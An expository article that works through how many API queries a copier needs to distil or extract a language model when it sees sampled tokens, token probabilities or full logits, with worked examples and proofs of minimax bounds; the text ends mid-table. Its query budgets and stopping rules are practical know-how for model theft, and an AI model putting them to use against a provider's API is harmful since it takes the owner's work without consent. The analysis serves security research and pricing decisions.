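# How much a copier learns from a model's outputs when it sees sampled tokens, their probabilities or full logits

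## Set up the problem: what the API reveals and how copying is scored

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Often the same firm owns both and wants a small, cheap model that behaves like its large one. But when a company sells access to its model through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send inputs and get answers back, a customer can train a student on those answers without the company's consent. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing.

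Every query costs the copier money, so whether copying pays depends a good deal on how many queries a decent copy takes. That number depends on what the API returns. Some APIs return only text, others add the probability the model gave each token it produced, and a few also give the probabilities of all the tokens it could have produced instead. More information per response should reduce the number of queries needed, and for a simple version of the problem, the size of that reduction is known up to constant factors.

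### From scores to a token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt (the text so far), it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

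Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| floor | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| roof | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

The total is e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰ ≈ 31.19, so "mat" has a probability of 20.09/31.19 ≈ 0.644. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. In every row it equals the logit minus 3.44, which is the logarithm of 31.19. A copier who has all four logits can therefore compute all four probabilities, and one who has the probabilities can recover the logits up to a constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't change the softmax output, so full logits and the full set of probabilities are equivalent for copying the teacher's behaviour. The equivalence fails when an API shows only the top few scores, a case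 that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*.

To write a longer answer, the model appends the token it just drew to the prompt and starts again. A 200-token answer is 200 small problems like the one in the table, each with its own prompt.

### Where the question came from

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They argued that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information. In a test on handwritten digits,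 a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. From experiments rather than a proof, Hinton and colleagues concluded that softened probabilities can provide "much more information per training case" than plain labels.

A year later, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same observation was a security problem. The researchers attacked the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. Those services returned a confidence value with each predicted class. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier with d input features and d + 1 unknown parameters, each confidence value gives the attacker one linear equation, so d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for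 the whole model. Even against the obvious defence of returning only the class, Tramèr and colleagues could build copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, though some model types required up to 100 times as many queries.

The factor of 100 comes from particular attacks on particular model types, and a better attack might shrink it. Zhao and Zhu (2023) studied how well the best possible copier could do in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*. They proved matching upper and lower bounds on the error for three kinds of access. The error falls as 1/√n in the number of queries n when the copier sees only sampled tokens, and as 1/n when it also sees probabilities. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

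### What one query yields

Let π\*(a|s) be the probability that the teacher gives to token a after prompt s, and let π\*(·|s) be the whole list of probabilities at that prompt. Zhao and Zhu distinguish the kinds of access by the record that each query adds to the copier's data.

| Access level | Record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token | (s, a) | the prompt, "sofa" |
| Sampled-probability | (s, a, π\*(a\|s)) | the prompt, "sofa", 0.237 |
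| Full-distribution | (s, π\*(·\|s)) | the prompt, and 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 |

They call these hard labels, partial soft labels and soft labels. They also include a sampled token in the full-distribution record, but it adds no information, since anyone who has the full distribution can draw as many tokens from it as they like.

Real models have offered each level of access. Zhao and Zhu wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's chat interface for GPT-4 returned only the response, an older interface for GPT-3 also returned the log-probability of every token in the response, and anyone could run the openly released GPT-2 and read all its logits. They saw a trend in which owners of stronger models disclose less. The trend still held in October 2026, when *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on copying agents that operate web pages, described the strongest teachers as black boxes that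 usually withhold the full distribution.

The access level also changes what the student trains on. In ordinary distillation, the target at each position is the teacher's full list of probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal version for text alone, where the target is one on the sampled token and zero elsewhere, and distillation becomes plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text. If the teacher prefers "mat" but the draw is "sofa", the target is (0, 1, 0, 0), which describes the teacher very poorly. Only the average over many draws approximates the teacher's probabilities, and the copier has to pay for each draw.

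Much of the security literature uses "hard label" in a different sense from the one here, to mean the teacher's single most likely class, or argmax. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) defines it that way, with ties going to the class with the smallest index, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) traces the setting back more than three decades, to work by Baum. Hinton and colleagues use the similar term "hard targets" for the correct answers in a training set, which need not come from the teacher.

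Sampled tokens can reveal much more than argmax answers, which always give the most likely token. If the copier sends the example prompt 1,000 times, sampling returns "mat" about 644 times, "sofa" about 237 times and "roof" about 32 times, so the copier can estimate the probabilities by counting. Argmax returns "mat" all 1,000 times. It would do the same for a teacher that gave "mat" a probability of 0.999, so repeating the prompt can't distinguish the two teachers. Argmax answers can still reveal information about a model's parameters when the copier can vary the input continuously and knows the model's general form, because the points where the answer changes from one class to another depend on those parameters. The cryptanalytic attacks use these points, which don't exist in a model with a finite list of unrelated prompts.

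In practice, sampling often falls somewhere in between. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's "mat" rises from 0.644 to 0.865 and "roof" drops from 0.032 to 0.002. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into argmax. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a copying experiment that collected its teacher's answers at low temperature to reduce random variation. A student trained on such answers learns the sharpened distribution. A copier who knows the temperature could in theory undo the sharpening, but "roof" would appear only about twice in 1,000 draws, which is very little data. Below, sampled-token access means a random draw from the same distribution that the student has to match.

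### How far the student is from the teacher

The score compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. It does not measure whether the teacher is right or how well the student performs any task. Nie and colleagues found that closeness to the teacher's distribution does not always correspond to recovery of its abilities, so a bound on closeness does not necessarily bound how much ability the student recovers.

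Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Suppose a student assigns 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to the four tokens. The differences from the teacher are about 0.144, 0.063, 0.063 and 0.018, and half their sum is 0.144. TV equals the largest gap between teacher and student in the probability of any set of tokens, which here is the gap on "mat" alone. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common.

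A teacher answers many prompts, so the score has to be an average. Let π̂ be the student and ρ(s) the probability that prompt s comes up. Zhao and Zhu score the student by

TV(π̂, π\* | ρ) = Σₛ ρ(s) · TV(π̂(·|s), π\*(·|s)).

Rare prompts count for little in the average, which can also hide a very uneven copy. A student with an average TV of 0.05 might be slightly off everywhere, or it might be perfect on 95% of the prompts, weighted by how often they occur, and entirely wrong on the rest. The score also depends on the choice of ρ. Tramèr and colleagues reported two errors for each copy, one over inputs that resembled the training data and one over inputs spread uniformly across the input space.

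The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π\*/π̂) weighted by the teacher's probabilities. For the student above, it is about 0.045. KL is the usual training loss in distillation, and it is infinite if the student gives probability zero to a token that the teacher might produce. The same mistake adds to TV only in proportion to the token's probability. *Minimax Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, lists the inequality TV ≤ √KL. In the example, TV is 0.144 and √KL is about 0.21. A small KL therefore guarantees a small TV, but a student with a small TV can still have an infinite KL. The rates that follow are for TV.

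### What a minimax rate means

An estimator is any procedure that turns n records into a student. Each estimator does better on some teachers than on others, and one that always outputs the same fixed student does perfectly if the teacher happens to be identical to it. Statisticians get around this by judging an estimator on its worst case. The minimax risk is the worst-case error of the best estimator:

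Rₙ = inf over π̂ of sup over (ρ, π\*) of E[TV(π̂, π\* | ρ)].

From right to left, E averages the error over random samples, sup takes the largest average error over all teachers and prompt distributions, and inf minimizes that worst-case error over all estimators. The sample complexity for a target error ε is the smallest n at which Rₙ ≤ ε. A copier could use it to decide how many queries to buy.

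Researchers usually bound Rₙ from above and below instead of computing it exactly. For an upper bound, they show that the error of one particular estimator stays below some level for every teacher, since the best estimator can do no worse. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every estimator. The standard method is to construct a small family of teachers that differ from one another but produce nearly indistinguishable records, so that any estimator must often confuse them. If both bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, then Rₙ shrinks at that rate too, though the constants in the two bounds may differ. Halving the error takes four times as many queries when the rate is 1/√n and twice as many when it is 1/n.

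An upper bound is more useful to the copier than a lower bound is to the seller. The upper bound holds for every teacher in the class, including the model the copier is paying to query. A lower bound guarantees only that some teacher in the class is hard to copy, and the seller's own model may well be easier. A company that treats a lower bound as the minimum needed to copy its model is therefore reading too much into it.

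### The assumptions, and a running example

Zhao and Zhu's basic model has S possible prompts and A possible tokens, both finite. The teacher is a table with S rows and A columns. The rows are unrelated, so what the copier learns about "The cat sat on the" doesn't help it with "The dog sat on the". With a single row, sampled-token access is the classical problem of estimating one discrete distribution from independent draws, which is the subject of Canonne's (2020) *A short note on learning discrete distributions*.

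For real language models, the table is extremely large. The Qwen3 model that Nie and colleagues use in their experiments has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so there are about 23 billion possible prompts of just two tokens. Zhao and Zhu point out that one can also treat a whole response as a single "token", but then A becomes extremely large instead of S.

In this setup, prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution ρ, which the copier never sees directly. Real copiers choose their prompts and can base each choice on earlier answers. A copier who could list every prompt and see the full output distribution for each would need to send each prompt only once, whereas random draws repeat prompts. Text generated token by token also fits the independence assumption poorly, because each prompt contains the previous one. Zhao and Zhu argue that their bounds still apply if ρ represents how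 often each partial text occurs.

Finally, the student starts with no knowledge, so its answer to a prompt that is not in the data is arbitrary. Real students have usually been pre-trained on large amounts of text and would guess "mat" or "sofa" without the teacher's help; Zhao and Zhu name this as a gap in their analysis. Prior knowledge and related prompts both help the copier. Since a copier can always ignore this help, the upper bounds still hold when these assumptions fail, but the lower bounds may not.

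The same example applies to every access level. A company sells a model that accepts S = 1,000 prompts and answers each with one of A = 50 tokens. The model's probability table has 50,000 entries, of which 49,000 are free because each row must sum to one. A copier with no prior knowledge receives answers to randomly drawn prompts and wants a student whose average TV from the teacher is at most 0.05. The problem is to find how many queries the copier needs when the API returns only a sampled token, the token and its probability, or all 50 probabilities.

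## Bound what sampled tokens alone can teach

With sampled-token access, the obvious way to estimate how likely "sofa" is after "The cat sat on the" is to count what fraction of the records with that prompt end in "sofa". Counting has a worst-case error of order √(SA/n), and Zhao and Zhu proved that no other method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Setting √(SA/n) equal to the running example's target of 0.05 gives n = 1,000 × 50 / 0.05² = 20 million queries. This figure ignores the constant, which matters a good deal.

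### Maximum likelihood is counting

A student that learns from text alone usually trains by maximum likelihood, adjusting its probabilities to make the observed tokens as likely as possible. This means minimizing the loss −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) over the n records. In the table model the rows are unrelated, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

Let n(s) be the number of records with prompt s, and n(s,a) the number of those with token a. Prompt s then contributes −Σₐ n(s,a) log π(a|s) to the loss. That is n(s) times the cross-entropy between the observed fractions n(s,a)/n(s) and the student's probabilities. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the fractions, which the student can't change, plus the KL divergence from the fractions to the student, which is zero only if the two agree. So the best student is

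π̂(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s).

If the example prompt comes up ten times and the teacher returns "mat" six times, "sofa" three times and "floor" once, the student's row is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Its TV from the teacher's row is about 0.076. If a prompt never comes up, the student has to guess the row for it.

### From one count to the whole table

Start with a single prompt and n draws, and write pₐ for the teacher's probability of token a. The number of times token a appears is binomial, with variance npₐ(1 − pₐ). Dividing by n gives the student's estimate, whose standard deviation is √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)/n). The average absolute error of an estimate centred on the truth is never larger than its standard deviation, so

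E[TV] ≤ ½ Σₐ √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)/n) ≤ (1/(2√n)) Σₐ √pₐ ≤ ½ √(A/n).

The second inequality drops the factor 1 − pₐ. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here implies that A numbers adding up to one have the largest sum of square roots when they are equal. For the cat prompt and 100 draws, the first bound is 0.068 and the last is 0.1. Most of the difference comes from dropping 1 − pₐ for "mat", which is a likely next token.

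With many prompts there is a complication. The score weights prompt s by its true frequency ρ(s), while the data contain it a fraction n(s)/n of the time. Suppose for a moment that the two are equal. Each prompt is then a separate problem with n(s) draws, and the expected error given the counts is at most

Σₛ (n(s)/n) · ½ √(A/n(s)) = (√A/(2n)) Σₛ √n(s) ≤ ½ √(SA/n).

The last step is Cauchy–Schwarz again, because the counts n(s) add up to n. Using the observed frequencies instead of the true ones costs at most Σₛ |ρ(s) − n(s)/n|. Its expected value is at most √(S/n), by the one-prompt result applied to the prompts themselves. The full bound is therefore

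E[TV(π̂, π\* | ρ)] ≤ ½ √(SA/n) + √(S/n).

With 50 tokens the extra term raises the constant from 0.5 to about 0.64. With a very large vocabulary it hardly matters.

S and A enter the formula only through their product, the number of entries in the teacher's table. Doubling the number of prompts therefore makes copying harder by the same amount as doubling the number of possible tokens.

This bound is on the average error. Zhao and Zhu also show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times √(S(A + log(S/δ))/n). For S = 1,000 prompts, A = 50 tokens and δ = 0.01, the logarithm adds 11.5 to A. Ignoring constants, a copier therefore needs about 23% more queries to be 99% sure of staying within the same error.

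Guaranteeing a small error with high confidence takes more samples when the error is measured in KL rather than TV. For a single prompt with K possible tokens and n samples, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, 2025) gives a rate of (K + ln(1/δ))/n for squared TV, with probability 1 − δ. For KL, the ln(1/δ) term is multiplied by ln K. The difference comes from very rare tokens, because underestimating their probabilities can greatly increase KL. If every token has a probability of at least about ln(K/δ)/n, the paper shows that estimating probabilities by counting achieves the TV rate for KL as well.

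### Teachers that the data cannot tell apart

Counting might use more samples than necessary, so the upper bound alone doesn't show that copying needs many samples. For the lower bound, Zhao and Zhu use a family of teachers whose differences are just too small for the data to reveal. They adapted the family from *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (Paninski, 2008). The construction is now a standard tool. *Model non-collapse* (2025), which studies estimating distributions recursively, also uses it and calls it widely known.

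Let all prompts be equally common, and group the tokens at each prompt into pairs. One token in each pair has probability (1 + Δ)/A and the other has (1 − Δ)/A. A hidden sign for each pair, plus or minus, decides which token is more likely. Each combination of signs defines a different teacher, so copying a teacher amounts to working out its signs. The table has SA/2 pairs, which gives 25,000 signs in the running example.

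Zhao and Zhu set Δ = 0.25 √(SA/n), so the teachers become more alike as the copier collects more data. With 20 million queries in the running example, Δ is 0.0125 and each pair receives about 800 draws. On average the favoured token appears 405 times and its partner 395 times, but the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 28, so the partner often has the higher count. A copier who picks the token with the higher count will get the sign right only about 64% of the time. With 80 million queries each pair would get four times as many draws, but Δ would be half as large, so the copier would still be right about 64% of the time.

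Next, the argument has to turn uncertain signs into error. The tool for this is Assouad's lemma. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) describes Assouad's method as transforming an estimation problem into multiple binary hypothesis tests. Here, each test asks for the sign of one pair. The lemma says that the worst-case error is at least the product of three quantities:

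- the number of signs, SA/2;
- half the TV between two teachers that differ in one sign, which is Δ/(SA);
- the overlap between the datasets that two such teachers produce, meaning one minus the TV between the distributions of their datasets.

The factor of one half appears because the student can give both tokens in a pair the same probability instead of choosing a sign. Its error is then half what it would be with the wrong sign.

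The first two quantities multiply to Δ/2. For the overlap, Zhao and Zhu use a standard inequality by which it is at least ½e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the two datasets. Flipping one sign changes only two of the SA entries in the table, and each by a relative amount of order Δ, so the KL over n records is at most 8nΔ²/(SA). With the chosen Δ this equals 0.5 whatever the values of S, A and n. The overlap is then at least 0.30, and the error is at least

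(e^(−0.5)/16) √(SA/n) ≈ 0.038 √(SA/n).

The choice of Δ is a compromise, because a larger Δ would increase the error from each wrong sign but also make wrong signs easier to avoid. The proof requires Δ ≤ 0.5, which means n ≥ SA/4, or at least 12,500 queries in the running example. With fewer queries, the worst-case error can only be larger, so it is at least 0.076.

Paninski had used the paired teachers to study how many draws it takes to notice that a distribution isn't uniform. For a fixed distance from uniform, this takes on the order of √A draws, whereas estimating the distribution takes many more than A. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, that is on the order of 100 draws to notice and far more than 10,000 to estimate. So a copier can learn some facts about a teacher's probabilities long before it can reproduce them.

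### What a matching rate does and doesn't tell the copier

The upper and lower bounds are both a constant times √(SA/n), so no training method can improve the exponent for the hardest teachers. But the constant is 0.5 in the upper bound and 0.038 in the lower, and the number of queries is proportional to its square, so the two bounds differ about 170-fold in the number of queries. Including the √(S/n) term makes the gap about 290-fold for 50 tokens.

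Most of this uncertainty comes from the proof. With Zhao and Zhu's choice of Δ, a student that ignores the data and gives every token the same probability has an error of only Δ/2 on the paired teachers, or 0.125 √(SA/n). These teachers therefore can't give a lower-bound constant above 0.125, even with tighter algebra.

For one prompt, the exact constant is known. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss*, show that as n grows with A fixed, the smallest achievable worst-case error approaches √((A − 1)/(2πn)) in TV, or about 0.40 √(A/n), and that counting achieves it. Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues (2015), in *On Learning Distributions from their Samples*, also derive tight bounds for this kind of error. The constant carries over to S equally common prompts, because the copier then faces S separate one-prompt problems with about n/S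 draws each. The overall error is close to 0.40 √(SA/n) once every prompt has plenty of draws.

For the running example, the different constants give these query counts:

| Basis | Constant | Queries for an average TV of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhu's lower bound | 0.038 | 29,000 |
| Exact constant for large n | 0.40 | 3.1 million |
| Upper bound for counting, main term only | 0.5 | 5 million |
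| Upper bound for counting, both terms | 0.64 | 8.2 million |
| Constant set to one | 1 | 20 million |

The best estimate for the hardest teacher is about 3 million draws, or roughly 3,100 per prompt. The 20 million figure is useful for comparing access levels if the constant is set to one for all of them, but it is about six times too high as a budget. The 29,000 figure is even riskier for a seller to rely on, because it is only what the proof can guarantee and is about a hundred times lower than the real requirement for the hardest teacher.

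Zhao and Zhu also simulated the counting student on one of the paired teachers, averaging 64,000 repeats at each sample size. On a plot of log error against log n, a 1/√n rate is a straight line with a slope of −0.5. They measured slopes of −0.525 for 10 prompts and 10 tokens, and −0.532 for 100 prompts and 25 tokens, fitting only the larger sample sizes in the second case. Both are slightly steeper than the theory predicts. The simulation tests only the counting student, so it can't confirm the lower bound, which covers all methods. On this teacher, a student that always guesses uniformly would have beaten counting.

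### Teachers that concentrate their probability

The paired teachers are almost uniform, whereas a language model that has just read "The cat sat on the" strongly favors some next tokens. For any fixed teacher with some randomness in its answers, the error from counting sampled tokens still eventually falls as 1/√n and no faster, but the factor in front is smaller for a more realistic teacher.

The derivation for one prompt already contains a bound that depends on the teacher, (1/(2√n)) Σₐ √pₐ. If A′ is the square of Σₐ √pₐ, the bound equals ½ √(A′/n), so A′ acts as an effective number of tokens. For the cat prompt, A′ is 3.1 instead of 4. If a teacher has 50 tokens and each is half as likely as the one before, A′ is only about 5.8, and copying it takes roughly an eighth as many queries as copying a uniform teacher. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) studies the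 case of infinitely many tokens, where no bound can hold for all distributions and the error depends on a quantity computed from the distribution itself.

Low entropy guarantees little about how accurately the copier can learn the distribution. Entropy is the average of −log pₐ, and it is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. Han and colleagues let the vocabulary be unlimited and required only that the entropy be at most H. The worst-case TV of counting is then about H/ln n for large n, and no student that outputs proper probabilities does better in the limit. With H = 1, that is roughly 0.14 after 1,000 draws of the same prompt and still 0.07 after a million. The hard distributions have a thin tail spread over an enormous number of rare tokens, and the copier keeps missing most of it. This can't happen with 50 tokens, but a long tail is possible with a vocabulary of 150,000.

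Zhao and Zhu's own refinement is for teachers that are nearly deterministic, meaning that they almost always give the same answer to the same prompt. Let ξ be the probability that the teacher gives to everything except its favourite token, at the prompt where this is largest:

ξ = maxₛ (1 − maxₐ π\*(a|s)).

This is the largest TV between any row of the teacher's table and the nearest row with all its probability on one token. (The paper's definition has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit its own definition of TV and makes no difference to the rate.) The error of counting is then at most a constant times

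√(ξSA/n) + S/n.

Both the theorem in the published version and the proof in the appendix have this form. The first term comes from the binomial variance. A token with probability close to 0 or 1 has very little variance, and the variances in a row add up to at most 2ξ. Using this bound in the Cauchy–Schwarz step replaces √A with √(ξA). The S/n term is the error from prompts the student hasn't seen yet, where it has to guess. If the teacher is fully deterministic, ξ is zero and only S/n remains, because one answer to a prompt shows the student everything it can learn about that prompt.

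If the teacher in the running example gives its most likely token a probability of at least 0.9 at every prompt, then ξ = 0.1, and the constants in the proof show that about 2 million queries are enough, compared with 8.2 million for an arbitrary teacher. The weakness of this bound is that ξ is a maximum over prompts. If the teacher has no clearly most likely token at just one prompt in 1,000, ξ is large and the bound returns to its worst-case form, even though the number of queries actually needed has barely changed.

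The bound is also loose when ξ is smaller than the target error. With ξ = 0.01 it gives about 220,000 queries, but a much simpler argument gives a lower number. If a student has seen a prompt once and always repeats the token it saw, its expected TV at that prompt is at most 2ξ = 0.02, and a student that uses the token frequencies from more draws does no worse on average. After n queries, the prompts that haven't come up have an expected total probability of at most S/(en), where e is 2.718. These two terms add up to less than 0.05 after about 12,300 queries. So for a copier who wants to imitate a very predictable model and doesn't care about its rare answers, about a dozen queries per prompt are enough, even when the API returns only text.

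### When the API returns only the most likely token

Some APIs let the customer set the temperature to zero, and some services always use zero. At that setting, one query per prompt reveals the teacher's most probable token, but further queries can't show how probable it is.

This limit is severe for copying probabilities. Consider a teacher that gives "mat" a probability of 1 and another that spreads its probability almost evenly over 50 tokens, with "mat" very slightly ahead. Under greedy decoding, both always return "mat". The total variation distance between them is about 0.98, so by the triangle inequality any student is at least about 0.49 away from one of them. If every prompt is like this, the worst-case error stays at about 0.49 or more, however many queries the copier makes. With random sampling, the error would approach zero as the number of queries grew.

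When the teacher is nearly deterministic, a student that puts all its probability on the returned token has a TV of 1 − maxₐ π\*(a|s) at that prompt, which is never more than ξ. With ξ = 0.01, the copier in the running example reaches an average TV of 0.05 after about 9,200 queries, fewer than the 12,300 from the argument for random sampling, because the answers contain no noise. But the error can stay as high as 0.01 however long the copier continues.

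Seeing only the teacher's most likely token can even reveal something that takes many random samples to learn. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, a single zero-temperature answer shows which is more likely. With random draws, the first token's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of draws and the noise in proportion to its square root, so the lead only reaches one standard deviation of the noise after about 2,500 draws. Zero-temperature answers are therefore better for a copier who only wants to reproduce the teacher's decisions, while learning the teacher's probabilities requires random draws or an API that returns the probabilities directly.

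## Add the probability of each sampled token

Some APIs return a sampled token with its probability, such as "sofa, 0.237", while others return only "sofa". When the probability is included, one record gives the copier the teacher's probability for that token at that prompt. A copier who sees only tokens needs about 1,800 draws of the prompt to estimate the same probability with a standard error of 0.01. Even with the probabilities, the copier still has to learn about tokens that haven't come up yet. Zhao and Zhu proved that with this kind of access, the smallest achievable worst-case error falls as SA/n instead of √(SA/n). Setting SA/n equal to 0.05 in the running example gives 1 million queries, compared with 20 million for sampled tokens alone.

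### What the sample has missed

Suppose the copier has sent the cat prompt a few times and has received "mat" with probability 0.644 and "sofa" with 0.237. "Floor" and "roof" must share the remaining 0.119. This is the missing mass, the total probability of the tokens that have not appeared in the sample. The student copies the two probabilities it has and must guess how to divide the missing mass. If it splits the mass evenly, its TV from the teacher is 0.028. If it puts everything on "roof", the TV is 0.087. No split can make the TV larger than 0.119, because the student and the teacher agree on "mat" and "sofa" and both give the unseen tokens a total of 0.119.

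The error at a prompt is therefore never more than the missing mass there, and the question becomes how much probability n draws are likely to miss. A token with probability p stays out of the sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and when it does, it adds p to the missing mass. For a single prompt this gives

E[missing mass] = Σₐ pₐ(1 − pₐ)ⁿ.

Common tokens add little to this sum because they almost always appear. Very rare tokens also add little, because missing them costs almost nothing. To find the worst case in between, take the derivative of x(1 − x)ⁿ, which is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − (n + 1)x). It is zero at x = 1/(n + 1), where the function equals (1/n)(1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹. That is less than 1/(en). Each of the A tokens contributes at most this much, so

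E[TV] ≤ A/(en).

For 100 draws from the cat prompt, the bound is 0.015, but the expected missing mass is 0.0012, nearly all of it from "roof".

The bound on the missing mass is close to the actual value for some teachers. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, found the distribution with the largest expected missing mass. When the number of draws, n, is somewhat larger than the number of tokens, A, this distribution has one heavy token and A − 1 equally light ones, each with a probability just above 1/(n + 1). With 50 tokens and 100 draws, giving each light token a probability of 1/101 produces an expected missing mass of 0.179, compared with a bound of 0.184.

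The copier can also compute the exact missing mass for a prompt by adding up the probabilities of the distinct tokens it has seen and subtracting the total from one. It can stop sending the prompt when the missing mass is small enough. With only sampled tokens, it would have to estimate the missing mass. The classical Good–Turing method, which Berend and Kontorovich describe, uses the share of draws whose outcome has appeared exactly once.

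### From one prompt to the whole table

Zhao and Zhu's proof for many prompts bounds the error at each prompt and then corrects for the difference between how often prompts appeared and how often they should have. There is a shorter way to get the same rate. Treat each combination of prompt and token as a single outcome. There are SA such outcomes, and a record contains a particular one with probability ρ(s)π\*(a|s). The student's average error is at most the total probability of the combinations that haven't appeared. This includes prompts that never came up, where the student may be entirely wrong. The one-prompt calculation now applies with SA in place of A:

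E[TV(π̂, π\* | ρ)] ≤ SA/(en).

In the running example, about 368,000 queries are enough for any teacher and any distribution of prompts. The figure of 1 million, like the 20 million for sampled tokens, comes from setting the constant to one.

The same shortcut helps with guarantees that hold with high probability. Zhao and Zhu's bound for this case includes a factor of log(S/δ) and a smaller term that also grows with it. For S = 1,000, A = 50 and δ = 0.01, the logarithms multiply the main term by about 17. Their proof uses Rajaraman and colleagues' result that, for δ up to 0.1, the missing mass of an alphabet of size N exceeds its average by more than 3√N ln(1/δ)/n with probability at most δ. Applying this result directly to the SA combinations removes the factor of 17. To be 99% sure of an average TV of at most 0.05, the copier needs about 430,000 queries, 17% more than it needs to meet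 that limit on average.

For any fixed teacher, the error eventually falls much faster than 1/n. If every combination that can occur has a probability of at least c, the expected missing mass is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, so doubling the number of queries squares the bound. The 1/n rate applies when the teacher can change with n, so that some tokens are always just rare enough to be likely to be missed. For a language model, c could be one in a billion or less, in which case the exponential decay would begin only after far more queries than a copier could realistically make.

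### Why no student can beat SA/n

Berend and Kontorovich's distribution isn't hard to copy, even though it leaves a lot of probability on unseen tokens. Its low-probability tokens are all equally likely, so a student can recover their probabilities by spreading the remaining probability evenly over the unseen tokens. To prove a lower bound, Zhao and Zhu needed teachers whose missing probabilities a student can't guess.

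They make all prompts equally common and group the tokens at each prompt into pairs, with one token left over. A coin toss for each pair decides which token has probability S/(n + 1), and the other has probability zero. The leftover token gets the remaining probability. Since each prompt comes up with probability 1/S, a record contains a particular token chosen by a coin toss with probability 1/(n + 1), which is where x(1 − x)ⁿ peaks. That token appears about once in n queries on average, but the chance that it never appears is at least 1/e, or about 37%.

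Once the live token has appeared, the copier knows both probabilities in the pair. Until then, the records contain no information about the coin toss. The probabilities of other tokens don't help, because they are the same whichever way this coin fell. The student can pick one token and be right half the time, or it can split the probability between the two. Either way, its expected TV from that pair is half of S/(n + 1). There are S(A − 1)/2 pairs in the table, and the average over prompts gives each a weight of 1/S. The expected error over all the coin tosses is therefore at least

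S(A − 1)/2 × 1/(2(n + 1)) × 1/e = S(A − 1)/(4e(n + 1)).

Some teacher in the family must be at least as hard to copy as the average, so this is also a lower bound on the worst case. The construction requires n ≥ S(A − 1)/2 − 1, because otherwise the live tokens' probabilities would sum to more than one.

The lower bound is about a quarter of the upper bound. One factor of two arises because half the paired tokens have zero probability, so the copier can't miss any there, and the other because guessing is right half the time. The argument needs an odd number of tokens, so the running example uses only 49 of its 50 tokens. The hardest teachers then require at least 88,000 queries, so the true worst-case requirement is between 88,000 and 368,000. This range is much narrower than the one the proofs gave for sampled tokens alone, where the best estimate was about 3.1 million.

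At 88,000 queries, each of these teachers has a favourite token with a probability of 0.73 at every prompt and 24 live tokens with about 0.011 each. A language model's output could plausibly have this shape, with one dominant answer and a tail of unlikely alternatives, so this lower bound is somewhat less artificial than the earlier one for sampled tokens, which uses nearly uniform teachers. The coin tosses are still artificial, because a pre-trained student could usually guess better than chance.

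### The wrong way to use the extra number

A copier can reach the SA/n rate only with a training loss that uses the revealed probability, and standard cross-entropy doesn't use it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation methods, includes experiments in which the student trains by maximum likelihood on one token per position drawn from the teacher. The teacher's log-probability doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. A copier who trains this way gains nothing from seeing the probability and still learns from token counts, at the √(SA/n) rate.

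A natural repair is to weight each record by the revealed probability:

−Σᵢ π\*(aᵢ|sᵢ) log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Multiplying each sampled token's log loss by π\*(a|s) weights likely tokens twice, because a random sample already includes each token roughly in proportion to its probability. The full cross-entropy at a prompt, −Σₐ π\*(a|s) log π(a|s), has the same weights but includes each token once.

By the same reasoning that made counting the solution for ordinary cross-entropy, the student that minimizes the weighted loss has probabilities proportional to n(s,a)π\*(a|s). As the data grow, n(s,a)/n(s) approaches π\*(a|s). Zhao and Zhu show that the student therefore converges to the teacher's squared probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Here is what happens to a teacher with three tokens:

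| Teacher | Squared | Student's limit |
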